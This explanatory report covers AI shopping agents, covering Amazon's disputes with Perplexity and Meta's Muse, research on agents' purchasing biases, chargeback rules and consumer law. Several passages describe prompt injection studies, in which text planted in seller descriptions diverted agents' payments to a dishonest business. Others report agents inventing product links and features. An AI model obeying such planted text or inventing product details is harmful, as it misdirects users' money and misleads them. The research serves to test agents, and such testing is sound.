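Perplexity's victory was narrow. The court did not decide whether Perplexity had broken Amazon's terms of service, and it did not require Amazon to admit any agent. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amazon filed an amended complaint on 21 September that relies more on contract law and accuses Perplexity of misleading the appeals court. Amazon says server evidence contradicts something Perplexity told the judges. If Amazon could show that Perplexity's own servers contacted the store, the main reason for the August ruling would no longer apply.

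### Amazon's block on Muse

Amazon can block AI agents without winning in court. On 20 September it began blocking Muse, Meta's personal agent, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from the service. Users who sent Muse to the store saw a notice that access by "an unauthorized AI agent" broke Amazon's conditions of use. Amazon complains that Muse doesn't identify itself and appears to capture customers' login details. Meta said at Muse's launch that the agent can use stored passwords without seeing them.

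The August ruling may protect Muse less than Comet. Muse runs on Meta's cloud servers, so its requests presumably reach Amazon from Meta's machines, not the user's. Cooley warns that such agents face greater legal risk. ChatGPT's agent mode has also used a browser on OpenAI's servers. TechSpot reports that Amazon is working to block agents from OpenAI and Google too.

Amazon objects when agents it doesn't control use its own shop, but it has no objection to agents paying for things elsewhere. Its cloud-computing arm, Amazon Web Services, belongs to the x402 Foundation and sells developers a service built on x402 that lets their agents pay for web content.

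Mastercard's partnership with OpenAI can't resolve this dispute. A Mastercard token would let ChatGPT pay at Amazon's checkout, but Amazon can block the agent before it gets there. Agent Pay's signed requests would identify agents, as Amazon demands, but would also make them easier to block.

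## What happens when an AI agent buys the wrong thing

In its lawsuit against Perplexity, Amazon argued that a shopping agent might not choose the best price or product, but the appeals court found Amazon's evidence weak. Researchers have tested this in mock shops, where they know which purchase is right. The best agents usually followed simple instructions, but some overlooked a cheaper identical product and many failed more complicated orders. No law in force in the United States, the European Union or Britain deals specifically with these mistakes, so shoppers, merchants and banks have to settle them under rules written for human buyers.

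### How page position and labels sway an agent

*What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (Allouah, Besbes and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in a mock online shop that showed eight products in two rows of four. The products were Amazon listings from eight categories, including toothpaste and washing machines. An agent looked at a screenshot of the page and put one product in the basket.

The newest models in the study included Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. They almost never failed when the researchers told them to stay within a budget or buy a particular colour or brand. They were less reliable at spotting a small advantage without a hint. When one of several otherwise identical listings was slightly cheaper, GPT-4.1 chose a more expensive one about 9% of the time. When one listing had a rating 0.1 stars higher than the rest, Claude Sonnet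 4 missed it in 28.7% of trials and GPT-4.1 in 15.1%. Shoppers would lose little from either mistake, and the agents made fewer errors when the differences in price or rating were larger.

To measure what sways an agent, the researchers made 500 versions of the page for each category, with random changes to positions, labels, prices and ratings. They asked for a product that would suit a typical person. They then fitted a standard model of choice, which gives each product a score *U* based on its features. The chance that the agent picks product *j* is:

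P(*j*) = exp(*U*ⱼ) / [exp(*U*₁) + exp(*U*₂) + … + exp(*U*₈)]

With Claude Sonnet 4, an "Overall Pick" label from the shop raises a product's chance of being picked from 10% to about 24%. The label adds 1.06 to the product's score, which multiplies its odds by exp(1.06), or about 2.9, so odds of 1 to 9 become 2.9 to 9. The table shows how three changes affect a product that the agent would otherwise pick 10% of the time.

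| Change to the listing | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Overall Pick" label | 24.3% | 19.9% | 42.6% |
| "Sponsored" label | 8.9% | 8.0% | 7.9% |
| Rating 0.1 stars higher | 15.4% | 20.3% | 16.0% |

Position mattered about as much. With Claude Sonnet 4, a product that had a 4.5% chance of being chosen in the bottom right corner was about five times as likely to be chosen in the middle of the top row. A seller whose product moved from the bottom row to the top could roughly double its price without Claude Sonnet 4 or GPT-4.1 choosing it less often.

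Telling the agents to ignore position made little difference. The effect also remained when the researchers replaced the web page with a ranked list of product data, similar to what merchants supply to ChatGPT or to Mastercard's Agent Connect. So giving an agent product data directly won't necessarily help it choose better.

Sellers can exploit these habits without lying. The researchers had another AI model rewrite one product's description to appeal to the agents, and told it not to invent features. The product's share of purchases rose by an average of 2.7 to 5.6 percentage points, depending on the shopping agent. In three quarters of cases the new text had no statistically significant effect, but one phone cover's share rose by 23.6 points.

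People also favour products at the top of a page. Allouah and colleagues did not run the same tests on human shoppers, so their results show that agents have biases, but not that agents choose worse than people do.

### Early offers and planted text

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) simulates a market in which AI agents act for both businesses and customers. In the larger version of this Microsoft experiment, 100 customers order from 300 fictional restaurants or contractors. A customer's agent searches for businesses, asks about prices and features, receives offers and pays for one.

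The researchers scored each purchase as its value to the customer minus the price. The value was twice the average price of the items if the business met every requirement, and zero if it did not. For example, if a meal costs $20 on average and a customer pays $18, they gain $22 if the restaurant has the live music they wanted and lose $18 if it doesn't.

When the researchers gave the agents the three best-matching businesses, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the highest possible total gain for customers. Agents did worse when they had to search for themselves, and they chose worse from longer lists of results. With 100 results instead of three, customers' total gain fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. The researchers ran GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, so it could probably have done better.

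One likely cause is that the agents decided too quickly. Depending on the model and the market, they accepted the first offer they received 60% to 100% of the time, and they almost never accepted the third. In a real market, this would reward the businesses that reply fastest, even if a slower competitor had a better price.

Bansal and colleagues also tested what happens when a dishonest business puts misleading text in its description. Some of the text contained false claims about awards or reviews, which can fool people too. Some used prompt injection, text planted in a page or message that an agent reads and wrongly treats as an instruction. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted nearly all of it. GPT-4.1 also did well, while Gemini 2.5 Flash was vulnerable to the strongest injection in the restaurant market. With GPT-4o and two small open models, injections often diverted every payment to the dishonest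 business.

Resistance varies greatly between models, which is a problem for any system that certifies agents, because a developer can change the model behind an agent after Mastercard has approved it. Allouah and colleagues found that one update to Gemini 2.5 Flash switched its preference from the bottom row of the page to the top, so a test result for one version may not hold for the next.

### Complicated orders in 2026 tests

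A weekly shop has dozens more requirements than a request for a blue mug. *ComboShoppingBench* (2026) asked agents to fill whole baskets within a budget and to use the best coupons. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did best but failed nearly 40% of the tasks, even though it passed each group of checks more than 83% of the time. Agents rarely missed coupons that could be combined, but often chose badly between coupons that couldn't be.

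Small error rates add up in orders with several requirements. An agent that gets each of five independent requirements right 90% of the time will get all five right only 59% of the time.

Agents can also buy too much. *Evaluating Open-Weight E-Commerce Agents with Environment-Grounded Verification* (2026) tested agents built on models that anyone can download, and reconstructed their final baskets. The most successful agent, which used Qwen3.5-35B, achieved the shopper's goal 66% of the time. It found 85% of the items the shopper wanted, but about 11% of what it put in the basket was not on the shopper's list.

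Other studies from 2026 looked at why agents fail:

- In *Shopping Companion* (2026), which analysed 69 failed attempts, agents claimed that products were "pet-safe" because of a word in the title, or attributed preferences to users without checking.
- *AgenticShop* (2026) found that AI models often gave detailed descriptions of products whose web links they had made up.
- Agents in *ShopSimulator* (2026) tended to ignore important attributes and to recommend a product before they had asked the shopper enough questions.

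All these figures come from test shops, and the newest models probably make fewer mistakes. Error rates for real purchases could be higher or lower, because users choose which tasks to delegate and can often check the order before they pay.

### Which mistakes a signature can stop

OpenAI has started with purchases that the user checks. It launched ChatGPT Wallet with Mastercard, Visa and American Express on 13 November 2026, two weeks after Mastercard disclosed the partnership. In *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026), OpenAI promises a security check for every purchase. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Wallet With Amex, Mastercard and Visa* (2026) reports that the user sees the items, the total and the card, then approves with a fingerprint or face scan. The card network then supplies a payment token for the purchase.

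The wallet first went to American subscribers of ChatGPT Pro. By 4 December, OpenAI and American Express had begun to extend it to Amex cardholders with cheaper Plus subscriptions (Apetrei, 2026, *ChatGPT Wallet rolls out to more American Express cardholders*). OpenAI plans to add spending limits and purchases approved in advance but has not set a date.

Verifiable Intent already allows limits set in advance. The table compares the two approaches for the kinds of mistakes researchers have observed, plus a wrong travel date.

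| Mistake | Limits signed in advance | Approval of the final order |
|---|---|---|
| The agent picks a dearer product from the top row | Missed if the price is within the limit | Usually missed, because the user doesn't see the alternatives |
| The agent adds unwanted items | Stopped if the budget or the item list is tight | Visible in the order |
| The agent invents a product feature | Missed | Missed unless the user checks the product page |
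| The agent books the wrong travel date | Usually missed | Visible if the screen shows the date |
| Planted text sends the payment to an unknown merchant | Stopped if the user listed permitted merchants | Visible if the user recognises the wrong name |
| Planted text promotes a worse product at a permitted merchant | Missed | Usually missed |

As with the Hong Kong airport ride, signed limits mainly contain theft and overspending, and approval works only if the user reads the order. Neither can reveal a better offer that the agent ignored. Mastercard acknowledges that credentials can be valid but "still misaligned with intent". In *Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its decisions?*, Wagman (2026) similarly distinguishes authorizing an agent to spend from authorizing it to judge.

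### How a disputed purchase becomes a chargeback

Cardholders charged back $34 billion in card payments to merchants in 2025, according to Apgar, in *Chargebacks*, a report that Mastercard sponsored. A dispute over an agent's purchase follows the same route as any other:

1. The shopper complains to the issuer, which may credit the account while it investigates.
2. The issuer chooses a reason code. For a Mastercard payment, code 4837 means that the cardholder did not authorise it, and code 4853 covers complaints about the purchase itself.
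3. The network passes the claim to the acquirer, which takes the money back from the merchant.
4. The merchant accepts the loss or sends evidence to contest it. If the two sides still disagree, the network can decide.

The choice of code affects who pays. Chargeflow, which sells chargeback protection to merchants, describes the usual outcomes in its guide *AI Agent Chargeback Liability* (2026). If the shopper denies authorising the purchase, the issuer typically bears the loss when a registered agent used an authenticated token, and the merchant does when the agent typed in card details. The merchant also pays when the shopper accepts that the agent made the purchase but complains about the item, unless the merchant can show that the order matched both the shopper's instructions and the listing.

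Merchants have less evidence in a dispute when the buyer is an agent. Ordinarily, a shop can show that someone on the customer's own phone compared three jackets and chose one. An agent leaves little browsing history, and its internet address belongs to the AI company. According to the newsletter of TinyFish, an AI-agent vendor, neither Visa nor Mastercard has a reason code for agents' mistakes. The two networks' public dispute guides provide no place to record what the user asked for or how the agent interpreted it.

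Too many disputes can cost a merchant more than the lost sales. Mastercard's monitoring programme applies when a merchant has at least 100 chargebacks in a month and they reach 1.5% of the previous month's payments. For example, a shop's customers might dispute 0.6% of ordinary orders and 6% of orders placed by agents. The overall rate would be 1.14% if agents placed a tenth of all orders, and 1.68%, above the 1.5% threshold, if they placed a fifth.

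### What American law protects

Two federal regulations limit what American consumers can lose when someone uses their card without permission. Regulation Z covers credit cards, and Regulation E covers debit cards and other electronic transfers from a bank account. The comparison below draws on Chargeflow's *Agentic Commerce Regulation in 2026* (2026).

| | Credit card (Regulation Z) | Debit card (Regulation E) |
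|---|---|---|
| What counts as unauthorised | Use by someone without actual, implied or apparent authority, with no benefit to the cardholder | A transfer by someone without actual authority, with no benefit to the consumer |
| Most that the consumer can lose | $50 | $50 if they report it within two business days and up to $500 after that, but there is no limit on later transfers if they miss the 60-day deadline |
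| Deadline for reporting | 60 days from the first statement that shows the error | 60 days from the statement |

An agent has actual authority to do what the user allowed. It has apparent authority if the user's behaviour gives others good reason to believe that it may act. If a user gives an agent a card and tells it to spend no more than $300, but it spends $400, the agent had no actual authority to spend that much. However, the merchant saw only a valid card and an ordinary order, so a bank could argue that the agent had apparent authority.

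Under the debit rule, a consumer who hands a card to someone else, such as a relative, is fully liable if that person exceeds the agreed limits, until the consumer tells the bank that the person may no longer use the card. This is the official interpretation of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency responsible for both regulations. The rule's own text seems more favorable to the shopper because it mentions only actual authority.

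Lawyers disagree about whether this reading extends to software. The law firm Goodwin's *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026) considers the question largely settled and says that someone who gives their credentials to an agent, "human or AI", is responsible for what follows. The Consumer Bankers Association, which represents retail banks, says the existing rules have "an uncertain application" to agents. The law firm Dickinson Bradshaw (2026) warns that banks might have to pay for agents' mistakes. In November, Chargeflow found no guidance on the subject from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau.

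The disagreement is partly about whether an AI agent can be the "person" to whom a consumer gives a card. Software is not a legal person, but the company that runs it is. Goodwin's view is probably the better prediction for an agent that the user chose and connected to a card, because otherwise users could disown any purchase they regretted.

Credit cards offer a second route, because the Truth in Lending Act, the law behind Regulation Z, lets consumers dispute goods or services that Goodwin says they did not accept or that the merchant did not deliver as agreed. A shopper has a good claim if the agent orders a green jacket and a blue one arrives, but a much weaker claim if the agent ordered blue by mistake, since the merchant delivered what it sold. Goodwin expects some shoppers who simply regret a purchase to claim a problem with delivery, and says merchants will bear the loss in practice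 when such claims succeed.

The United States doesn't seem close to passing new laws on AI agents. In September, Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, said this was not the time for them, but he also warned companies against using agents to avoid blame. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, has asked the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau to update Regulation E so that people who use an approved agent keep their right to have errors corrected.

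### The card networks' rules on agents

Visa has the clearest rule, which favours banks and merchants. Its rulebook of 24 October 2026 makes the cardholder responsible for any action of a registered agent provider, as if the cardholder had made the payment. Visa also requires agents to buy only within the user's criteria and to keep an order confirmation available for at least 120 days. But it has not created a separate dispute procedure or told issuers how much weight to give the new rule, so Chargeflow expects disputes to go through the normal process.

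According to Global News, a Visa executive named Forestell said in June that in a dispute, Visa would still ask whether the consumer intended the purchase and whether the merchant processed it correctly. The normal dispute process works badly in a case he described, where both did their part but "something happened in the middle". Visa's solution is to collect more data with each payment, which may help identify who made the mistake but doesn't determine who pays for it.

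Mastercard's public transaction rules don't mention agents, according to a May 2026 legal analysis that Chargeflow cites. Mastercard's published principles for agents require clear user intent, secure credentials and a verifiable agent, but don't assign liability. On 30 September, Mastercard added more tools to Agent Pay, including a score that estimates how likely an agent is to have started a payment, but its announcement didn't cover disputes. Mastercard may have stricter terms in its private contracts with agent companies, but shoppers who haven't seen those terms can't rely on them.

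American Express has gone furthest to protect shoppers. In April it announced that it would cover purchases that registered agents make in error (Fortune, 2026). The company can afford this while agents buy very little. Luke Gebb, its head of innovation, told Fortune that there had "probably been as many press releases" on agentic commerce as transactions.

### Authentication and refunds in Europe

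The European Union's second Payment Services Directive generally requires strong customer authentication for online payments. The payer must confirm their identity with at least two of three things: something they know (such as a PIN), something they have (such as a phone), and a physical trait (such as a fingerprint). The approval must also apply to a specific amount and payee. A shopper who approves a finished order on their own phone can meet these requirements. They are harder to apply when an agent makes the purchase later, while the user is asleep, at a price that wasn't known when the user gave the instruction.

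If a customer did not authorise a payment, the bank normally has to refund it by the end of the next business day. Customers usually lose at most €50 unless they acted fraudulently or with gross negligence. They may also have eight weeks to reclaim a card payment if they had not agreed an exact amount and the charge was higher than they could reasonably have expected. These rules do not help someone who authorised a purchase at a fair price and received the wrong thing.

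European consumer law lets people return most goods they buy online within 14 days without giving a reason, so an agent's choice of the wrong jacket may cost only the return postage. This right to withdraw does not cover airline tickets.

Under British law, a payment is authorised if the payer consented in the way they agreed with their bank or payment company. Someone else can start the payment for them, so an agent can take part, but it may be unclear whether the user's consent covered a particular purchase. The Treasury asked for views on agents' payments in a consultation that closed on 6 October, and had not published its response by mid-November.

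On 11 November, the European Commission proposed the first EU rules written for AI agents that buy for consumers, as part of its Digital Fairness Act. Users would choose whether to confirm every purchase, some or none, and would keep their consumer rights in all three cases. An agent's provider would also have to disclose any payment it receives for proposing a purchase, and get the user's confirmation. Fines could reach 6% of a company's worldwide turnover. The European Parliament and the member states still have to agree on the text, and the rules would not apply until 12 months after entering into force.

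### What OpenAI agrees to pay for

OpenAI accepts very little of the risk. Under its terms for ChatGPT Wallet, as Chargeflow describes them, OpenAI does not decide or fund refunds or chargebacks unless the law requires it, though it may share its records of a purchase. The user's approval covers only the merchant, items, amount and delivery details on the screen, and the user must approve the purchase again if an important detail changes.

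Merchants get little protection from OpenAI either. OpenAI's terms for shops that supply product data limit its total liability to $1,000 and require the merchant to cover certain claims against OpenAI. A large retailer might negotiate better terms, but a small shop probably can't.

These terms are similar to those of many other intermediaries. The terms make some sense while users approve every order, because the user has seen the basket and the merchant controls the goods and the returns. They will be harder to defend if OpenAI lets users approve purchases in advance, because its software will then make the final choice.

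### A $600 flight on the wrong date

In January, a passenger in the United States asks an agent to book a flight for "3/4". She grew up in Britain and means 3 April, but the agent buys a $600 non-refundable ticket for 4 March with her Mastercard credit card. She notices three weeks later. American rules generally allow passengers to cancel for free within 24 hours of booking if they book directly with an airline at least a week before departure, so she could probably have got her money back if she had checked her receipt and cancelled that day.

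The table shows who would probably bear the loss in this case and in three variations on it. These are predictions from the existing rules, because courts and regulators have not yet settled the main questions.

| Cause of the wrong date | She approved the final booking | The agent booked within limits while she was away |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous instruction | Passenger | Passenger |
| Agent ignored a clear instruction | Passenger, if the screen showed the date | Probably the passenger, who may have a claim against the agent's provider |
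| Text planted by a dishonest seller | Probably the seller | Seller, or its acquirer if the seller has disappeared |
| Text planted by someone else | Probably the passenger | Passenger or issuer |

**The instruction was ambiguous.** She allowed the agent to buy a ticket for 3/4, which most Americans would read as 4 March, so she can hardly say the payment was unauthorised. A complaint about the purchase would probably fail too, because the airline is ready to fly her on the date it sold. She loses the $600, apart from any taxes or credit the airline returns. She could complain that a competent agent would have asked which date she meant, but that complaint would be against the agent's provider, not the airline.

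**The agent departed from a clear instruction.** This time she wrote "3 April", but the agent booked the flight for 4 March. If she used ChatGPT Wallet and the screen showed the March date, her fingerprint approval is strong evidence against her. If the screen showed only the airline and the price, she can argue that she never approved the date.

Her position is more complicated if the agent booked while she was away. The agent had no actual authority to choose 4 March, but it had permission to buy a flight, and the airline may have had no reason to suspect a mistake, so her bank could decide that the agent had apparent authority. If she had used a debit card, the CFPB's reading would probably make her liable as well. With a Visa card, the bank could also cite Visa's rule on cardholder responsibility.

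A signed record would help her most if it included the April date and the airline received the record. The airline would then struggle to show that the order matched her instructions and might lose the chargeback. A record containing only a price limit and the airline's name would support the airline's case.

She could still make a claim against the company behind the agent. The law firm Goodwin says such cases depend on what the user said, what the agent understood and what records exist. It gives the example of an agent that books a connection too short for the passenger to clear customs and recheck her bags. The ticket meets every stated condition, but the passenger could argue that a usable connection was an obvious condition too. A clear date makes for a stronger claim, but legal fees could easily exceed $600. An American Express card might be simpler, since the company designed its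 cover for mistakes by registered agents.

**Planted text misled the agent.** If a ticket seller planted the text to sell unpopular March seats, the passenger can complain that the seller deceived her. The seller should lose the chargeback, but if it has closed and can't pay, its acquirer has to bear the loss.

The hardest case is when a stranger planted the text, perhaps in a review, and the airline did nothing wrong. The passenger would say that an attacker caused the purchase. Her bank could reply that the agent she chose used a valid token to buy a ticket in her name. Regulation E protects people when a thief obtains their card by fraud, but this attacker never had the card and only influenced the software that did. If the bank accepted her claim as fraud, and the agent had paid with an authenticated token, the bank would typically bear the loss. Her claim would be much stronger if the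 ticket were in the stranger's name, because she would have received no benefit from the payment, which both regulations require.

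## Whether people let AI agents buy for them

Few shoppers have had a dispute like the one over the $600 flight, because few let an agent complete a purchase. Many more use AI while they shop, and figures in announcements about "AI shopping" often combine the two groups. Such a figure can include a person who asks ChatGPT which running shoes suit flat feet, another who clicks from the answer to a shoe shop, and a third who has an agent order the shoes, although only the third needs anything like Agent Pay.

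People use AI for help with shopping far more than they let it buy for them. In surveys, more than half of adults say they have used AI for help with shopping. But AI assistants account for under 1% of visits to retailers' websites, and at one large payment company, orders placed by agents make up about 5 cents of every $100 handled.

### Asking for advice

In November 2026, 54% of adults had used AI for at least one shopping task, but only 23% trusted it to handle transactions for them (Wahba, 2026, *Black Friday will put AI shopping agents to the test*). These are presumably American adults, since the article is about American retailers. *More Than Half Of Shoppers Used AI On Black Friday* (Manic, 2026) reports that a similar share used AI to choose what to buy that day.

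Surveys of what people plan to do give higher figures. In September, 69% of American consumers surveyed by the company Impact said they would use AI for holiday shopping, according to EMARKETER's *Cyber Week will show how well retailers have adopted AI* (2026). They mostly wanted to find deals, compare prices and get summaries of promotions. None of the uses EMARKETER lists involves letting the AI pay.

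Some of the polling comes from companies that would profit from agent payments. Visa commissioned a Morning Consult poll on holiday shopping, and the payments trade press runs its own surveys. PYMNTS's *Black Friday's Biggest Spenders Let AI Lead the Way* (2026) reports that people who used AI for most of their Black Friday purchases expected to spend 46% more than average. This doesn't show that AI made anyone spend more, because people with long shopping lists have more reason to ask for help.

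The same doubt applies to retailers' figures for their own assistants. Walmart says users of its assistant, Sparky, spend 35% more per order than its average customer. Sparky advises these shoppers, but they still pay in Walmart's usual way.

### Clicking through to a shop

A Bain analysis in November 2026 found that AI assistants accounted for less than 1% of retailers' web traffic, Wahba reports. The share is growing, but more slowly than before. On Cyber Monday, 30 November, visits to American retail sites from AI sources were 91% higher than a year earlier and 1,373% higher than two years earlier, according to Adobe's *U.S. Cyber Monday Hits Record $15.6 Billion Online* (2026). These figures imply growth of about 670% from 2024 to 2025.

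These visitors have become much more valuable to shops. The table compares Adobe's figures for visits from AI sources with those for all other visits.

| Visits from AI sources | Cyber Monday 2025 | Cyber Monday 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Share ending in a purchase | 17% higher | 72% higher |
| Revenue per visit | 35% higher | 103% higher |
| Time on the site | 36% longer | 94% longer |
| Pages viewed | 2% more | 47% more |

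If 3 in every 100 ordinary visits ended in a purchase, about 5 in every 100 visits from an AI source would. Even so, if AI sources sent 1% of a shop's visits, slightly more than Bain found, and each of those visits earned 103% more than other visits, they would bring in only about 2% of its online revenue.

Adobe sells marketing software, including tools for reaching AI agents, so it benefits if this traffic looks important. Its figures also can't establish that visitors from ChatGPT buy more often than visitors from a search engine, because the comparison group mixes search advertising with email and social media. Someone who taps an advert while looking at friends' photos is less likely to buy than someone who has just asked ChatGPT for a particular kind of laptop.

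The gap also varies with the season. *AI traffic drives higher sales for US retail sites* (Sugue, 2026) reports, again from Adobe's data, that visitors from AI sources were 90% more likely to buy than others in September. The gap was probably narrower on Cyber Monday because most people who visit a shop that day intend to buy something.

Walmart gets new customers from ChatGPT at about twice the rate it gets them from search engines, according to the marketing news site PPC Land. Daniel Danker, the Walmart executive responsible for product and design, says this is partly because heavy ChatGPT users tend not to be typical Walmart customers.

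### Orders that agents placed in November 2026

The payment company Stripe recorded $20 million in orders placed by AI agents between Black Friday and Cyber Monday, according to a New York Times figure cited in *AI Is Supposed to be the Future of Shopping* (Landymore, 2026). The article compares this with the $40 billion in total payments that Stripe processed over the same days in 2025. Agents' share was therefore about 0.05%, or slightly less if Stripe's total grew this year. The low figure is fairly credible because Stripe wrote the Agentic Commerce Protocol with OpenAI and would benefit from reporting a higher one. The figure excludes agents' orders that other companies processed.

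Manic reports that agents placed about one order in 6,150 on Black Friday, or 0.016%. This is roughly consistent with Stripe's figure, because agents' orders tend to be larger. Forter, a company that screens online orders for fraud, reports in *Agentic BFCM* (2026) that the average agent order on its network this season was $218, against $98 for direct purchases. If agents' orders are a little over twice the usual size, 0.016% of orders would be about 0.036% of spending.

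Forter counted 197 times as many agent orders over the long weekend as in the 2025 peak season. It did not publish the number of orders, and a rise from 10 to 1,970 would produce the same multiple. Shopify, which supplies software for online shops, reported 3.3 times as many sales through AI shopping agents as last Black Friday. Ehsan (2026) points out in *Shopify Says AI Shopping Agents Are Selling 3.3x More* that nobody has put a dollar figure on those sales. The gap between the two multiples suggests that the companies are counting different things. Forter counts only orders that an agent completed, and leaves out purchases in which AI gave advice or sent the shopper a link.

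Between 23 and 29 November, Meta's Muse placed 53% of agent orders on Forter's network, xAI's Grok 19% and ChatGPT 18%. A separate ChatGPT agent that operates websites placed another 2%. Muse had first appeared on the network only about two months earlier, in the week of 21 September.

Muse has changed how agents pay as well as how often. In the week of 7 September, 15% of agent orders went through shops' ordinary web pages, and the rest went through protocols such as OpenAI's. By late November, 80% went through web pages. Mastercard doesn't require merchants to check a Verifiable Intent record for these orders, so most agent orders now use the route with the fewest checks on what the shopper authorised.

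Mastercard's earnings statements describe Agent Pay transactions in many countries but don't give their number or value. Stripe's $20 million total gives an idea of the scale. If all of it had been charged to Mastercards, the network would have earned about $38,000 at its average of 19 cents per $100.

### Instant Checkout in ChatGPT

OpenAI has already tried to get many people to buy inside ChatGPT. On 29 September 2025, it launched Instant Checkout for American users of the free, Plus and Pro versions, starting with US Etsy sellers. Shoppers gave OpenAI their payment and delivery details and bought products without leaving the conversation. Built In's *OpenAI Equips ChatGPT With Online Shopping Capabilities* named Glossier, Spanx and Steve Madden among the Shopify merchants due to follow, and said that buying several items at once would also come later.

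Besides bringing in sales, Instant Checkout could help merchants rank higher in ChatGPT. OpenAI said ChatGPT ranked products purely on relevance, regardless of the fee merchants paid. But when several merchants sold the same product, the ranking also depended on whether they offered Instant Checkout, along with price, quality and availability, as Fortune (2025) reported.

Walmart joined Instant Checkout about a month after its launch and offered roughly 200,000 products through it. In March 2026, Danker told WIRED that products sold inside ChatGPT had about one-third the conversion rate of products that required a click to Walmart's website.

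Danker blamed the design of Instant Checkout, which sold one item at a time. Walmart's customers tend to build a basket over several days, adding peanut butter in the app and a birthday present on the website. In remarks that PPC Land reproduces, he said customers feared that paying for each item separately would bring them five boxes instead of one. Buying a television this way was especially frustrating because nothing prompted the customer to add the cables.

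Vitamins and protein supplements were among the top sellers, particularly to people who had asked ChatGPT about weight-loss drugs and learned that they should get more nutrients. Items expensive enough to avoid a delivery charge also sold well. Shoppers can decide on these purchases in one conversation, regardless of what else is in the basket.

Walmart's comparison has weaknesses. The public figure is a ratio without the underlying rates, and Walmart doesn't seem to have randomly assigned shoppers to the two checkouts. People who click through to a shop may already be keener to buy than people who see a button in a chat, which would widen the gap. Walmart also had a commercial reason to prefer its own site, where it sells advertising and can suggest more products. But a difference this large is hard to explain entirely by those causes, and Walmart had helped promote the service it was now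 criticising.

Other companies have had mixed results. Microsoft, which launched a similar checkout in its Copilot assistant in January 2026, claimed 194% higher conversion when shoppers clearly intended to buy. But Microsoft sells the service, and the figure covers the shoppers most likely to buy anyway. Meta had phased out checkout inside Facebook and Instagram by August 2025 and sent shoppers back to merchants' websites.

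### What OpenAI changed in 2026

On 24 March 2026, OpenAI said that Instant Checkout was less flexible than it wanted. Merchants could now use their own checkouts while OpenAI concentrated on helping people find products. Digital Commerce 360 (2026) reported that in the same month Shopify was changing its approach to ChatGPT so that shoppers would complete purchases on the merchant's own site, which opens in a browser inside the ChatGPT app.

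Walmart put its shopping assistant, Sparky, inside ChatGPT. Shoppers log in with a Walmart account, and their basket syncs with Walmart's website and app. They complete the purchase in Walmart's own system, according to The Paypers. Sephora also planned a ChatGPT app that included its loyalty scheme, and intended to add checkout later, according to Axios' *Retailers split on AI checkout options amid mixed results* (2026).

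TechInformed noted that after the March announcement, OpenAI's documentation still listed Instant Checkout as available to approved partners. Forter was still seeing ChatGPT orders through the Agentic Commerce Protocol in November.

ChatGPT Wallet, launched on 13 November, is a second, redesigned attempt at payment. It works through OpenAI's agents, including its always-on "dots", and its payment token is meant to work with merchants' existing systems. An agent could therefore fill a whole basket at a shop that sells both groceries and birthday presents, which would address Danker's main complaint. The user still has to approve every order.

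Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be ‘safe and easy to use’* that OpenAI is not taking a cut of these purchases for now. Without the merchant fee it planned in 2025, OpenAI has less immediate reason to push users towards the wallet, but merchants also have less reason to resist it.

The wallet was about two weeks old on Black Friday and was open mainly to Americans who pay for ChatGPT Pro, so the season's figures can't be used to judge it. OpenAI says it limited availability at first to learn from how people use the wallet, and that merchants still need to avoid accidentally blocking agents.

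### What this means for the Mastercard partnership

OpenAI had moved away from its own checkout seven months before Mastercard disclosed their partnership. Mastercard still collects its usual fee when someone finds a blender through ChatGPT and pays for it by Mastercard on Walmart's website. If sales inside ChatGPT are poor, Mastercard misses out only on the extra business it hoped to get from agents.

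A bigger doubt is that Agent Pay may not address why people didn't buy. At the wallet's launch, Mastercard's Sherri Haymond said that a purchase by an agent "should strengthen, not bypass, the trust built into payments", according to Newsroom America. But Danker's explanation of why people didn't buy through Instant Checkout was mostly about baskets and delivery. A payment token makes a transaction safer, but it doesn't combine a shopper's items into one delivery.

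Distrust may still have played a part. PPC Land argues that shoppers were reluctant to give payment authority to an AI company, and the 23% who trust AI with transactions are a small minority. If distrust was the main obstacle, familiar card protections and a fingerprint check could help considerably. Walmart's results can't show whether it was, because Instant Checkout combined an unfamiliar payment method with an inconvenient basket.

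### Why so few people let agents buy

Stripe's head of economic research, Ernie Tedeschi, thinks it is too soon to expect more. He called agent purchases a "three-month-old technology" and said its users seem to be coming back. Forter's count supports him on growth, since agent orders at the end of November were 16 times their level in the first week of September. Holiday shopping explains only part of that rise.

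The agents are also still unreliable. In autumn 2026 Visa had 22 AI agents shop for a television, a laptop and a hair appliance, with 15 shopping trips each. Only 57% of the trips ended in a suitable purchase or suggestion, according to Wahba. Many agents misunderstood what the shopper wanted or didn't ask an obvious question, such as whether the television had to work with games. Visa sells services for agent payments, so it has no obvious reason to exaggerate these failures. Someone who gets the wrong laptop is unlikely to let an agent buy the next one. Some shops also turn agents away.

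Another view is that better agents won't change much, because people want advice but prefer to buy things themselves. Brian Stempeck of Evertune, a company that tracks how AI models portray brands, calls the growth "definitely disappointing". Bryan MacDonald, a marketing director whom Landymore also quotes, says shopping is "not really a problem to be solved". Danker, whose company supports shopping agents, thinks the idea that all shopping will become automatic "might be a little bit far-fetched", because people enjoy choosing clothes and things for their homes.

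Adobe's data offer some support for this view. Shoppers who arrived from an AI source stayed almost twice as long as other visitors and looked at 47% more pages, up from 2% more a year earlier. They seem to use the AI's answer to start looking for themselves, since shoppers who wanted AI to make the decision might be expected to buy quickly and leave. However, Adobe measures people who clicked a link, so its data would miss anyone happy to leave the whole purchase to an agent.

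Sales totals won't separate the two explanations, since both predict low use today and some growth. More detailed figures from OpenAI, Meta, Stripe or a large retailer could:

| Figure | If the products are the problem | If shoppers prefer to pay themselves |
|---|---|---|
| Orders that users reject at the approval screen | Most contain a mistake | Most are correct, and users often buy the same goods at the shop |
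| Repeat purchases by people whose first agent order went well | Common | Rare |
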